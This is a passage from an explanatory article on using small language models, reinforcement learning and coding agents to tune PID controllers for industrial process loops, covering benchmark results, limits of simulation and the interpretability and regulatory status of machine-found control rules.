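Qwen3-0.6B is small enough to run on a single graphics processor at the plant. Without training, it mostly copied controller gains from the examples in its instructions, and when these failed it repeated them. The researchers then trained it on 40,000 examples with gains from internal model control, a standard tuning formula, which raised its first-attempt success rate. Reinforcement learning raised the rate further, but only because the researchers stopped it early. In validation tests, the success rate fell from 54.5% after 100 training steps to 19% after 800.

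In the four loops the paper describes in detail, the IMC formula had a lower accumulated error than any of the language models. But the formula needs a model of the process, while the language models in the hosted tests worked from the loop's response and delay. The language models are therefore most useful where nobody has a process model and no engineer has time to tune the loop.

Shou and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't show that the method is ready for a plant. The simulated loops had no measurement noise, valve limits or sticking valves. If a valve stuck, a tuner that can only change gains would keep changing them even though the valve was the problem. Failed attempts also cost more on real equipment. Each simulated test covered 4,000 seconds, so eight attempts would take almost nine hours of production.

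*AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently because language models are unreliable at arithmetic. Its agents turn written requirements into constraints and controller code, with an industrial boiler as an example. A language model then sets the range for each gain, and a conventional optimiser finds the values in a closed-loop simulation.

None of these studies tested its extracted rules, agent-written controllers or gains on real equipment. Shou and colleagues cite a water-tank experiment in which a language model failed to regulate the process when controlling it directly. Having the model adjust the PID gains instead worked better under normal conditions, but its adjustments became irregular when the measurements drifted. The closest hardware evidence is still the two-tank rig on which Lawrence and colleagues used RL to tune a PID controller.

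### A stronger heuristic to compare with

Comparisons between RL and heuristics have usually matched a controller trained over thousands or millions of simulation steps against whatever rule an engineer had time to write. A coding agent can now search for better heuristics on a similar scale. It can try delays, filters and combinations of measurements that an engineer might not think of, and an optimiser can tune more constants than anyone would tune by hand. The plant still has to pay for a simulator, but one built for RL can be used for both.

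A fair trial would compare the existing rule after tuning, the best rule found by a search, and the neural network. Each would get the same amount of simulation and be tested on conditions not used to develop it. If the searched rule performs nearly as well as the network, managers have little reason to accept a controller that operators can't adapt when a pump fails. If the network performs much better, managers can see how much money they would lose by choosing the readable rule.

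Engineers can read a rule without understanding it. The falling-film controller multiplies one measure of wave shape by 0.9217264, and Garnier and colleagues caution against reading such coefficients as a physical model. The plant should keep the search log, the rejected versions and the tests with the code, so that a later engineer can find out which parts of the rule matter.

The EU AI Act's exclusion for human-defined rules may not cover a rule that software extracted or wrote, even if it is only three lines long. An engineer who takes ideas from the software's results and then designs a simpler rule would have a stronger case for the exclusion and would probably find the rule easier to maintain.
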